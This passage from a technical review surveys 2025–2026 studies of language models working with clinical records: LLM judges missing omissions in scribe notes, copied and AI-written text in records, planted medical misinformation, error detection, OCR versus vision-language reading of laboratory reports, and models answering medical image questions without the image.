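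The strict standard also affects the omission figure. The panel confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses or measurements but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because a wrong number is easy to verify, while confirming an omission requires judging what belongs in the note. In earlier audits by people, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

### Whether a second model notices

Many developers check scribes with an LLM judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on 293 notes from which they removed a fact and 202 in which they added or altered one. Each was paired with a version of the same note without the planted error.

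The eight designs tested differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge rated the faulty note below its clean version, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.50. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A judge from a different model family showed the same pattern.

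In practice, a judge sees one note and no clean twin. The table compares two of the eight designs with the two methods that worked better:

| Method | Flagged, with an omission | Flagged, clean |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes/no on accuracy and completeness, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists facts first, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

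Neither rewording the prompt nor having a program search for a better one made the ordinary judges usable. Both of the better methods look for omissions by listing the facts that the transcript establishes and checking whether each one is in the note. One is a pipeline that does this in separate steps and flags a note if any critical fact is absent. It costs about $0.45 per note and identifies the missing fact. The other uses a single prompt, which costs about a tenth as much but returns only a score. The single prompt found 59% of critical omissions, compared with 40% for the pipeline.

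The list accounted for only part of the improvement. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts would have lost much of the information, since one missing fact among 38 lowers the average by only 2.6 points. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

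Both methods almost always failed when the note repeated the removed fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes and the single prompt flagged four. Whether these count as failures is debatable, because someone who reads the whole note can usually still find the fact, but will miss it if they read only the section where it belongs.

The authors build commercial evaluation tools at Composo and designed the pipeline themselves. The pipeline also resembles their method for building the test, which began by listing facts from each transcript. A simpler fact-by-fact method with different prompts ranked omissions about as well, which suggests that this resemblance doesn't explain all of the pipeline's advantage. A physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with an ordinary judge, but that physician was one of the authors. They have published the test notes,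 prompts and judgements, so others can repeat the work.

They also tried both methods on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of these groups, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the strict panel had rejected. Resetting the single prompt's threshold for these notes cut its false-alarm rate to 5.2%, but it then missed about two-thirds of the notes with a confirmed omission.

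## Copied, false and AI-written statements in the record

Clinicians paste old notes into new ones, and language models now write some of the text, so the record a model reads may contain statements that are out of date or were never true. In experiments from 2026, repeated text did little harm as long as it fitted in the prompt. Unsupported statements did more harm because models often carried them into the next document.

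### What copying does to a statement

Grattan and colleagues describe a case in which an intensive care resident wrote that a patient's ScvO2, a measure of the oxygen left in blood returning to the heart, had improved and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. Repeating this in the next note would be redundant if it were still true. But the line was still in the note after the ScvO2 had fallen and the team had restarted the drug, so it was outdated and contradicted the medication log.

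Some false statements in the record were never true, such as a dose of dobutamine recorded for a patient who never received the drug. Copying seldom creates these errors, unless someone pastes text into the wrong patient's chart, a risk mentioned in the interview study *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*. But it does spread them, and Steinkamp and colleagues warn that an error can reach so many notes that it becomes impossible to correct.

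A model can ignore redundant text. It can spot an outdated statement if it sees the dates and the later evidence, and it should report a contradiction that it can't resolve. A false statement is hardest to catch when nothing else in the record contradicts it, because the model could use only medical knowledge to question it, and many false statements are medically plausible.

Grattan and colleagues checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes from 2022 against orders, results and the medication log. They found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. Of these errors, 61% were omissions, 28% described something other than what staff had done, and 11% were statements that were no longer true. Only these outdated statements became more common as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). In 10% of the notes, the whole physical examination came from another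 author. One reviewer did all the checking, so the counts depend on that person's judgement.

### Whether length alone does harm

Long notes are said to confuse models simply because they are long. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) supports this for general tasks. Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, did worse as the researchers padded the input with only blank space, but Gemini's score on school mathematics rose by 8.6% at 30,000 tokens.

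Evidence from patients' records is mixed on whether longer records make models less accurate. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) found that accuracy on clinical decisions fell as patients' histories grew longer, and that the models' explanations used less of the decisive evidence, though questions about patients with long histories may also be harder. *MedicalBench* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.02) between the length of a note and GPT-5's accuracy at extracting medical concepts from it.

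In the Finnish study, Llama-3.1-70B fell only from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of records to 93.8% on the longest. Llama-Poro-2-70B fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded its supported input length, so its drop is little evidence of how well a model reads a long record that does fit.

None of these comparisons used two versions of the same patient's record, so they can't separate length from difficulty.

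### Removing the repeats

In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) shortened records with TRACE, a program that deletes template text and keeps only the first copy of anything pasted. Epic, a widely used American record system, logs which templates and earlier notes went into each new note, but not which characters came from them. To locate the copied text, TRACE finds the longest stretch that each source shares with the finished note, then repeats the search on the text to either side. It ignores matches shorter than 50 characters.

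For notes without such logs, a second step classifies a sentence or paragraph as template text if it appears in more than five patients' records, and as a copy if it appears more than once in one patient's record.

TRACE removed 47.3% of the text in the records of 1,000 randomly chosen Stanford patients, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. Two physicians reviewed passages TRACE had marked as templates, mixed with random passages, without knowing which were which. They judged that the notes' authors had written between 0.3% and 6.6% of the characters in the marked passages.

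Cahoon and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from full and shortened records. With the shortened records, average F1 was 0.004 higher for 276 liver-transplant patients and 0.009 lower for 100 deliveries, and both differences could be due to chance. Predictions of heavy bleeding after birth, readmission and five-year survival also changed little. TRACE removed only 12% to 31% of the text in these groups, so the results don't show that removing half a record would be harmless. The researchers chose their threshold for an acceptable loss, 0.05, after seeing the first results, but the confidence intervals for extraction rule out an average loss of more than 0.023.

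The main gain is therefore lower cost. Stanford would save a projected $1.0 million to $13.6 million over three years, depending on the model. This estimate assumes one query per patient encounter, with the model reading the whole record at full price each time.

Keeping only the first copy of a statement has a drawback when facts change. Suppose doctors write "continue heparin" on Monday and paste it into every note until Friday. TRACE keeps only Monday's instruction. That removes two misleading copies if the team stopped heparin on Wednesday, but if the patient is still taking it, the later notes lose some weak evidence of that. The experiment hardly tested this because many of the extracted facts were long-term conditions or details of a delivery, which seldom change. TRACE also doesn't check whether a statement is true, so it keeps one copy of a false statement that appears ten times.

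### When a model writes the extra text

An AI summary repeats the record in new words, so a program that looks for matching text would probably miss most of the repetition. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how such summaries affect the next model that reads the record. They used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database that still includes progress notes. Seven open models each read a patient's notes and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The researchers compared the results with what the patient's doctor had written.

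Before the models read the notes, the investigators inserted extra ones that made up between 5% and 50% of the final record. For a record of 6,000 words, a 25% share means adding 2,000 words, or ten notes of about 200 words each. The added text was of four kinds, matched for length and position:

- summaries of the earlier notes, written by the model Qwen3.8-27B;
- problem lists and plans copied from the earlier notes;
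- random passages copied from the earlier notes;
- generic template wording with no facts about the patient.

AI summaries differ from copied text in both who wrote them and what they contain. To separate these two effects, Liu and colleagues had Qwen reword the copied problem lists while keeping every finding and its degree of certainty. If AI wording were the problem, the reworded copies should be as harmful as the summaries.

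The table shows ROUGE-L results for the main reader, Gemma-4-26B, in percentage points. ROUGE-L measures the overlap between two texts by their longest shared sequence of words.

| Comparison | 10% of record | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summaries minus copied problem lists | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Reworded copies minus copied problem lists | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| AI summaries minus reworded copies | −0.28 | −0.59 | −0.92 |

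All seven models lost between 0.66 and 1.13 points when AI summaries made up a quarter of the record. Rewording made no measurable difference, so the loss came from the summaries' content. Qwen, which read notes it had generated, was affected about as much as Gemma. When inserted text made up half the record, another model rated Gemma's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with random copied passages.

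Liu and colleagues call the effect modest, about half the size of the variation between repeated runs of a single summary. For one patient, it would be indistinguishable from that variation, but the experiment detects it by averaging over 300 admissions.

Some of the loss may not come from errors. When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, Gemma's output contained about four more claims than with copied problem lists. The share of claims that the doctor's summary supported fell by 3.7 points, but the share that contradicted it barely changed. The scores compare each output with the doctor's summary rather than the full record, so a true detail the doctor left out counts against the model. Perhaps the inserted summaries made minor facts look important by repeating them, though the experiment didn't test this.

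The copied and template text also provides the best test of whether length alone harms the outputs. Even when this text doubled the length of the record, the outputs stayed about as good as those from the original notes. Much longer records could still cause problems, because the original records had at most about 32,000 tokens.

### Diagnostic overcall

The same team also studied diagnostic overcall, in which an AI-written note lists a possible diagnosis that the record doesn't support. In their example, a doctor mentions cancer recurrence only because the patient keeps asking about it, and writes that it is unlikely. A model may treat this as a sign that the doctor is actively considering a recurrence.

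Qwen reworded a passage from each patient's notes as a control, then added an overcall, which is an unconfirmed diagnosis, in hedged terms such as "possible" or "not excluded". The added diagnosis was either related, meaning that it often accompanies the patient's main diagnosis in MIMIC-III, or unrelated, meaning that it seldom does. The investigators counted the overcall as passed on if the reader's summary mentioned the diagnosis when given the altered passage but not when given the control.

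| Reader | Related, passed on | Unrelated, passed on | Rated accuracy, original records (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

For the main reader, the difference between related and unrelated diagnoses could be due to chance. The two readers with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the most overcalls, perhaps because better readers miss less of what is in the notes. The readers were told to preserve the record's hedges and almost always did. None stated the diagnosis as confirmed in more than 0.6% of cases. As with the potassium result of 3.6 that should have been 5.6, the error was in the record and the model reported it faithfully.

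Longer insertions were more likely to be passed on. Nemotron's overcalls typically added five or six words, compared with 16 for Qwen's, and the main reader passed on only 10.2% of Nemotron's related overcalls and 8.3% of its unrelated ones.

The overall quality scores didn't reflect any of this. Across 70 comparisons of summaries with and without an overcall, only two differences were statistically significant, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. An average hides one extra clause, as it does a single wrong dose, even if that clause leads to a needless scan. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying each error and judging its potential harm, which would avoid that averaging.

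A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the insertions against the full records and judged only 14 to be true overcalls. Most of the others were reasonable given the record. The investigators had checked that each diagnosis was absent by looking at billing codes and searching for its name, which could miss a condition recorded under another name. The 24.6% figure therefore includes both unsupported diagnoses and some that a doctor might have listed anyway.

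Seven of the 14 true overcalls reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of them would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The team chose equal numbers of cases with and without propagation, so the proportion here is not an estimate of the usual rate.

The experiment also can't show how often AI tools write overcalls in practice. These tools also add other kinds of unsupported detail. In the scribe census by Fox and colleagues, for example, pain that "started yesterday" became "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026".

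### One false recommendation in a discharge summary

In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, February 2026), Omar, Sorin and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested models on confident falsehoods, which lack the warning a hedge gives the reader. Physicians added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real MIMIC discharge summaries. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The team also used 140 health myths from social media and a set of invented cases.

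Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that language models accepted false medical information in 46.1% of tests with discharge summaries, compared with 8.9% for Reddit posts. The overall rate was nearly a third. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that these failures occurred even though the basic prompt asked the models to identify false medical information.

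Acceptance rates also varied widely among the 20 models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements and Gemma-3-4b-it accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, while most of those with more than 30 billion stayed below 25%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused almost every request. A fair comparison would also need each model's rate of false alarms on unaltered notes. All the models named here are old, and larger current ones may do better.

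Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concludes that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between sources can't establish that, because each source contained different falsehoods. The social media set included a claim about putting garlic in the rectum, while one discharge summary advised dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it. The laxative advice is more plausible however it is written. A cleaner test would put the same false claim in a discharge summary and in a Reddit post.

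The framing tests give better evidence because they changed the wording around the same claim. Acceptance rose when the prompt attributed the claim to an experienced senior clinician. It fell by almost 20 points when the prompt stated that many people supported the claim.

### Finding errors within the record

The usual test of error detection is MEDEC, a set of 3,848 clinical texts that covers errors in diagnosis, management, treatment, medication and the organism causing an infection (*Medmarks*, 2026). Each text has either no error or one wrong sentence. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, asked models whether each text contained an error. Some of the texts came from exam questions, and others were real hospital notes to which annotators had added errors.

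The researchers also had GPT-5 improve the prompt by reading a model's mistakes on training texts, along with the correct sentences, and rewriting the instructions. The program then kept the versions that worked best on a separate set of texts. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would score about 50%.

| | Examination texts | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% |
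| GPT-5, standard prompt | 72.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5, improved prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, standard prompt | 60.2% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, improved prompt | 70.0% | 67.1% |

With the standard prompt, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 did little better than guessing on hospital notes. The improved prompt raised its score on these notes by 15 points, even though the training texts all came from exam questions. Much of the initial weakness was therefore due to the instructions rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

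Medical knowledge helps less with outdated statements. "Stopping dobutamine" makes medical sense, and only the medication log shows that it is no longer true. A detector for such errors has to compare the note with another source, which can work very well when that source is small and fixed. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) tested RAD-LINTER, a trained model that compares chest X-ray reports with evidence from the image. It flagged 97.7% of inconsistent items and only 0.6% of consistent ones, on a test balanced so that a system using only one of the inputs would score 50%.

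In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 8,042 items in 105 hospital notes from MIMIC-III with the database's tables and labelled 2,195 of them (27%) as inconsistent. The share was 42% in discharge summaries and about 16% in physicians' and nurses' notes. Annotators counted an item as inconsistent whenever the tables did not support it, so these figures include facts that nobody entered in a table as well as real contradictions.

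Kwon and colleagues also built a detector, EHR-Inspector. It splits a note into topics, works out the date of each event, sets aside past history and future plans, and searches the tables for evidence on the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more lenient of two marking schemes, it found and correctly labelled 80% of the items in physicians' notes. An earlier system, CheckEHR, reached 28% with the same model.

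That 80% covers consistent and inconsistent items together. Since 84% of the items in physicians' notes were consistent, a program that found every item and called them all consistent would score higher without detecting any errors. By this measure, EHR-Inspector is much better than its predecessor at locating and checking statements, but the measure does not give the share of inconsistencies it catches. With every model tested, its most common mistake was to reach a verdict before searching enough of the tables.

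## Reading scanned laboratory reports and other page images

Some results exist only on a scanned or photographed page, so software that checks notes against the record's tables cannot use them. In tests from 2025 and 2026, vision-language models copied photographed text more accurately than ordinary OCR programs, but text from a good OCR program still helped models read laboratory tables. A model that reads the image directly may write a likely word instead of the printed one.

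### What has to survive from each row

Each row of a laboratory report contains five items: the test name, the measured value, the unit, the reference range (the values expected in healthy people) and an abnormality flag, such as "H" for high. Only their position on the page shows that they belong together. If the page is tilted or curled, the right end of one row can line up with the left end of another. A stamp can cover a unit, and software may read straight across two side-by-side tables as if they were one. *Citrus-V* (2025), a medical model trained partly on documents that Chinese patients uploaded, reports that vision-language models have the most difficulty with laboratory reports.

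Suppose a tilted photograph shifts the reference ranges up by one row. The software reads every character correctly, but pairs the results with the wrong ranges:

| Test | Result | Printed range | Range after the shift | Flag after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 139 mmol/L | 135–145 | 3.5–5.0 | High |
| Potassium | 5.6 mmol/L | 3.5–5.0 | 2.5–7.8 | Normal |
| Urea | 6.1 mmol/L | 2.5–7.8 | None | None |

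The potassium row now has the right name, value and unit, but the wrong range makes a high result look normal, which could mislead a doctor deciding whether to add spironolactone. Nothing in that row looks odd, but a reader could spot the fault in the sodium row, because no laboratory would give 3.5–5.0 as a normal range for sodium. A program that compares each range with the usual one for that test could catch both errors.

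### Two ways to read a page

An OCR pipeline finds and crops the lines of text, recognises the characters, and puts the lines in reading order. A language model then sorts the text into fields. A vision-language model does all of this in one step, converting the image into numbers and generating the fields token by token using both the image and the patterns it learned in training.

| Error | OCR, then a language model | Direct reading | What could reveal it later |
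|---|---|---|---|
| Missed line | The language model never receives the line | The model skips the line | Counting the rows on the page |
| Misread character | May leave an odd string, such as "5.b", or a low confidence score | May give a normal-looking value | A second reading by another system |
| Broken row | Plain text loses the positions | The model misaligns columns | Comparing units and ranges with the usual ones |
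| Invented value | The language model adds it | The model adds it | Searching for the value in separate OCR text |

A pipeline's intermediate text makes errors easier to trace. Reading the page image directly produces no such text, but a system can provide other evidence. *RAPTOR+* (2026), which extracts data from cancer referral forms, links each value to a box on the page so that a person can check it.

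Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, traced errors through a phone-based pipeline, using 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions. On handwritten sheets, 43 of 45 drug entries never reached the language model in readable form. On typed sheets, the language model caused 22 of the 25 misses, mostly by picking the wrong text. Better OCR would therefore have helped with the handwritten sheets but done little for the typed ones.

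The pipeline also checked the model's output against the OCR text using rules that together cut the number of unsafe outputs, such as a clinic's name listed as a drug, from 45 to 1 without removing any correct drug. But one rule replaced each frequency and duration with numbers within 50 characters of the drug's name. That distance could extend into the next prescription line, and the rule introduced seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs. Like the shifted potassium range, the misplaced values were real entries from elsewhere on the page.

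Jayaraman then fixed how the pipeline cropped sloping lines and replaced the language model with a small vision-language model that reread those lines. The share of drugs found rose from 8% to 67%. The new version found every typed drug but only 20 of the 45 handwritten ones, and it took 61 seconds to read a page instead of about 12. It may do worse on other documents, because one person wrote all the handwritten sheets and Jayaraman developed and tested the system on the same documents.

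### Counting wrong characters, words and numbers

The character error rate (CER) compares a system's output with the correct text:

CER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of characters the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and *N* is the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is calculated the same way, using words instead of characters. If a system reads "Potassium 5.6 mmol/L" as "Potassium 3.6 mmol/L", the CER is 5% (one of 20 characters is wrong) and the WER is 33% (one of three words).

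*Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* used both measures to compare eight systems on 60 photographed ultrasound reports from an Indian hospital. It also measured numeric accuracy, the share of printed numbers that a system reproduced exactly. The first three systems in the table are vision-language models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers.

| System | CER | WER | Numeric accuracy | Seconds per page |
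|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 VL | 3.1% | 7.8% | 95.0% | 55 |
| Phi-4 MM | 3.5% | 7.5% | 94.4% | 67 |
| InternVL-3.5-4B | 4.0% | 9.6% | 92.7% | 11 |
| GOT-OCR 2.0 | 10.1% | 39.5% | 83.2% | 4.9 |
| docTR | 10.8% | 17.3% | 88.4% | 0.8 |
| PaddleOCR | 11.1% | 18.3% | 67.4% | 14 |
| Surya | 13.5% | 22.0% | 82.1% | 1.7 |
| Tesseract | 18.9% | 27.6% | 75.6% | 0.6 |

In the table, the vision-language models were the most accurate on all three measures. CER alone is a poor guide to clinical usefulness, since docTR and PaddleOCR had almost the same CER but differed by 21 points in numeric accuracy. The researchers also removed punctuation before calculating CER and WER, so a lost decimal point that turned 5.6 into 56 would count as an error only in numeric accuracy. GOT-OCR's high WER came mainly from missing and extra spaces.

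Even 95% numeric accuracy leaves one number in 20 wrong or missing. If such errors were independent, only 36% of reports with 20 numbers would have every number right (0.95<sup>20</sup>). The study also didn't test whether each number was still paired with the right measurement.

Blur, shadows and rotation had little measurable effect on the vision-language models, although most of the photographs had only mild defects. The models sometimes copied text from another document visible in the background, which in a clinic could add one patient's results to another's record.

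### MedRepBench

*MedRepBench* (Shang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recover the links between the items in each row of a laboratory report. The dataset has 1,925 images of Chinese medical reports, including photographs, screenshots and electronic documents from an online medical service. The main evaluation uses only the laboratory reports. A model must give each test's name, value, unit and reference range, and say whether the result is abnormal. The scoring program first matches tests by name, then marks the other four fields separately.

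Field-level recall is the share of a field's correct entries that the model recovered. Each cell below shows recall in per cent, first from the image alone and then with OCR text added. DeepSeek-V3 received only the OCR text.

| Model | Name | Value | Unit | Range | Abnormal or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.5 / 96.7 | 72.3 / 87.4 | 78.8 / 90.2 | 77.6 / 90.7 | 75.8 / 86.6 |
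| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90.1 / 95.9 | 76.3 / 84.7 | 79.3 / 87.7 | 81.6 / 89.2 | 59.7 / 84.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | 88.7 / 94.7 | 64.8 / 85.6 | 75.6 / 88.8 | 69.4 / 89.9 | 66.7 / 77.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.2 / 95.3 | 71.3 / 84.9 | 75.6 / 88.0 | 70.6 / 88.8 | 67.9 / 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – / 96.5 | – / 88.8 | – / 90.8 | – / 92.6 | – / 89.1 |

OCR text improved recall on every field for all nine vision-language models. From the image alone, Llama 4 Maverick found 88.5% of the test names but the correct value for only 72.3% of the tests, so the value was wrong or missing for nearly one in five of the tests it named. Shang and colleagues found that models given only the image misread small print, misaligned nested tables and missed abnormal results.

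Because each field is scored separately, the shifted potassium row would get three out of five, and its value would count as correct. The results don't include the share of rows with all five fields correct, which matters more to a doctor.

The test also favours OCR, because Shang and colleagues created the answer key by running a proprietary medical OCR system and having DeepSeek-R1 sort its text into fields. If the OCR system misread a value, a model that repeated the mistake could be marked right and one that read the page correctly could be marked wrong. This is probably uncommon, since human reviewers agreed with more than 97% of the fields in an audit of 200 reports. The test also excludes badly blurred, low-resolution and cut-off images, which OCR is most likely to misread.

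These choices may explain why OCR looks better here than in the ultrasound study, which used general-purpose OCR programs on unfiltered photographs. *DISCO* (2026) found that neither design was clearly better at transcribing French prescriptions. The better design seems to depend on the quality of the OCR program and the images.

Shang and colleagues also trained InternVL3-8B in two stages. The first stage used about 15,000 examples of report interpretation. The second used 800 laboratory reports and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in EHR-RobustGym, with average recall across the five fields as the reward.

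| InternVL3-8B | Average recall, image only | Average recall, with OCR text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7% | 87.0% |
| After supervised training | 73.3% | 82.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 79.5% | 87.4% |

Reinforcement learning added 6.1 points when the model was given only images, enough to pass the much larger Llama 4 Maverick (78.6%). But the supervised training before it had made the model worse at this task, so the gain over the original model was 4.7 points. With OCR text, the two training stages together added only 0.4 points.

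### Newer models and real photographs

MedRepBench did not test commercial models, and newer versions have replaced most of the open models it tested. Tan (2025), in *Coherent Interpretation of Entire Visual Field Test Reports*, found that GPT-4o, an older commercial model, extracted the overall sensitivity and reliability measures from 60 single-page eye-test reports without error. These reports probably vary much less in layout than laboratory reports from many hospitals.

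*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models released up to September 2026 on 1,475 computer-generated pages, 200 of them medical. Each page has a clean version, a version with simulated damage and a version recaptured in practice, usually with a phone. Compared with the clean pages, average scores fell by 3.3 points with simulated damage and 11.6 points on the recaptured pages, so simulation alone would have badly underestimated the problem.

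General-purpose vision-language models lost 9.3 points on recaptured pages, while specialised multi-stage systems lost 14.2. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest on those pages, falling only from 80.0 to 75.7 out of 100. These scores combine text, tables and mathematical formulas, so they don't show how often a model would misread a laboratory value. Models also made errors on clean images. HunyuanOCR, a specialised model, left the $3,845 total out of a table in a medical bill.

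### Writing a likely word instead of the printed one

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misreading, such as mistaking a faded "e" for "c", from hallucination, in which the model writes a word that suits the sentence but has no support in the image. Hallucinations are harder to notice because the result reads well. On 175 pages of Uruguayan archives, Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate (CER) of 1.7%, far below that of any conventional OCR program, but its mean was 11.2% because it failed badly on a few pages. It also silently corrected some of the original misspellings.

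Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested for such corrections on 1,455 pages of ordinary web text in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters on each page and printed the altered text clearly, so a faithful reader should copy it as it stands. They made three kinds of change:

- **Scrambled:** the inner letters change order, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
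- **Visually similar:** lookalike letters replace the originals, giving "stsndord".
- **Random:** unrelated letters replace the whole word, giving "xkpmewqi".

On English pages, scrambling raised the word error rate of the two conventional OCR programs by less than 0.2 points. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's by 1.9 points and InternVL3.5-4B's by 6.9, but Gemini 3 Flash's by only 0.1. Scrambling also led to errors on unaltered words, where Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate rose from 0.4% to 2.9%.

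Lee and colleagues report that some models "rewrite" a quarter or more of the altered words, but the percentages in their table are shares of only the words that a model got wrong. Qwen3.5-4B made errors on 3.0% of scrambled words, and 27% of those errors restored the original word, so it restored about 0.8% of all scrambled words. The same calculation gives about 5% for InternVL3.5-4B. None of Gemini 3 Flash's errors restored the original word.

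Telling the model to copy everything exactly and correct nothing reduced the errors caused by scrambling but did not eliminate them. With this instruction, scrambling raised Qwen3-VL-4B's WER by 1.1 points instead of 2.0. But the instruction also raised its WER on unaltered pages from 0.3% to 0.7%, so it could do more harm than good on pages with few misspellings.

This evidence comes from general documents, and the experiment left all numbers unchanged. When Qwen3-VL-4B had to read a single highlighted word, it restored 4.9% of scrambled words and none of the random ones, perhaps because random letters don't resemble any particular word. It is unclear whether the model would treat a laboratory value more like a scrambled word or a random one, since a scrambled word has one obvious correction but a potassium result could plausibly be many different numbers.

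A second test by Lee and colleagues used 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes, which resemble a laboratory's sample numbers. OCR pipelines had a median F1 of 93.5%, compared with 68.6% for direct reading. But the pipelines passed their text to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the models that read the pages directly were all small, so the difference may partly reflect model strength.

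The closest medical evidence is *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), which tested four commercial models on 200 real prescriptions from Indian clinics. It measured how often each model filled in a field that was blank on the page, and how often it skipped a hard-to-read field that human annotators could make out.

| Model | Blank fields filled in | Hard-to-read fields skipped |
|---|---|---|
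| GPT-5.6 | 7.4% | 22.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.7% | 19.9% |

The two models that skipped the fewest difficult fields also filled in the largest number of blank fields. The models named the wrong active ingredient more often than they invented an entire drug. They usually had to work out the ingredient from a brand name.

These figures show that models add information to medical pages, but they don't measure how often models replace a legible value with a more likely one. To test this directly, researchers could print laboratory reports with clear but unusual results, such as a potassium of 7.9 among otherwise normal values, and count how often a model changes those results to more typical ones.

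## Combining text, measurements and images when one is absent or contradictory

An accurate transcription keeps almost everything on a laboratory report, but an X-ray or a photograph of a rash can contain evidence that appears nowhere else in the record. A multimodal model should use each modality and still respond properly when one is missing. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models often answered questions about medical images nearly as well without the image. This can mean that they cope well when an image is missing, or that they never used the image.

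### Using, needing and coping

A model *uses* a modality if changing the modality's content changes the model's answers. A question *needs* a modality if the other evidence isn't enough to answer it. A model *copes* without a modality if it gives the response that the remaining evidence supports, which may be that the question can't be answered without the missing scan.

Removing the image doesn't separate these properties. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, each with five options, about patients who have both an X-ray and a radiologist's report of it. These figures are invented:

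| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Report and X-ray | 80% | 80% |
| Report only | 78% | 78% |
| X-ray only | 70% | 20% |

Model A and Model B both lose two points when the X-ray is missing, but for different reasons. Model A can use X-rays, but it can also get the same finding from the report. Model B ignores X-rays, so its answers are no better than guesses when the report is missing. A hospital might notice this difference at night, when an X-ray can be ready hours before its report.

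### Questions without their pictures

In a series of stress tests from 2025, researchers removed the images from 1,141 questions from the medical journal *JAMA* and 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They also selected 175 NEJM questions that need the image. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent with the image and then without it:

| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM, image needed |
|---|---|---|---|
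| GPT-5 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 / 74.9 | 80.0 / 65.0 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 / 78.4 | 75.9 / 66.5 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 / 68.9 | 66.9 / 37.3 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

Clinicians who rated the question sets judged that the text alone was enough to answer most of the JAMA questions, so the small losses there are weak evidence of whether the models can read images. The 175 selected questions are more informative. Without the image, GPT-5 answered 66 of them correctly, while guessing among five options would give about 35, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

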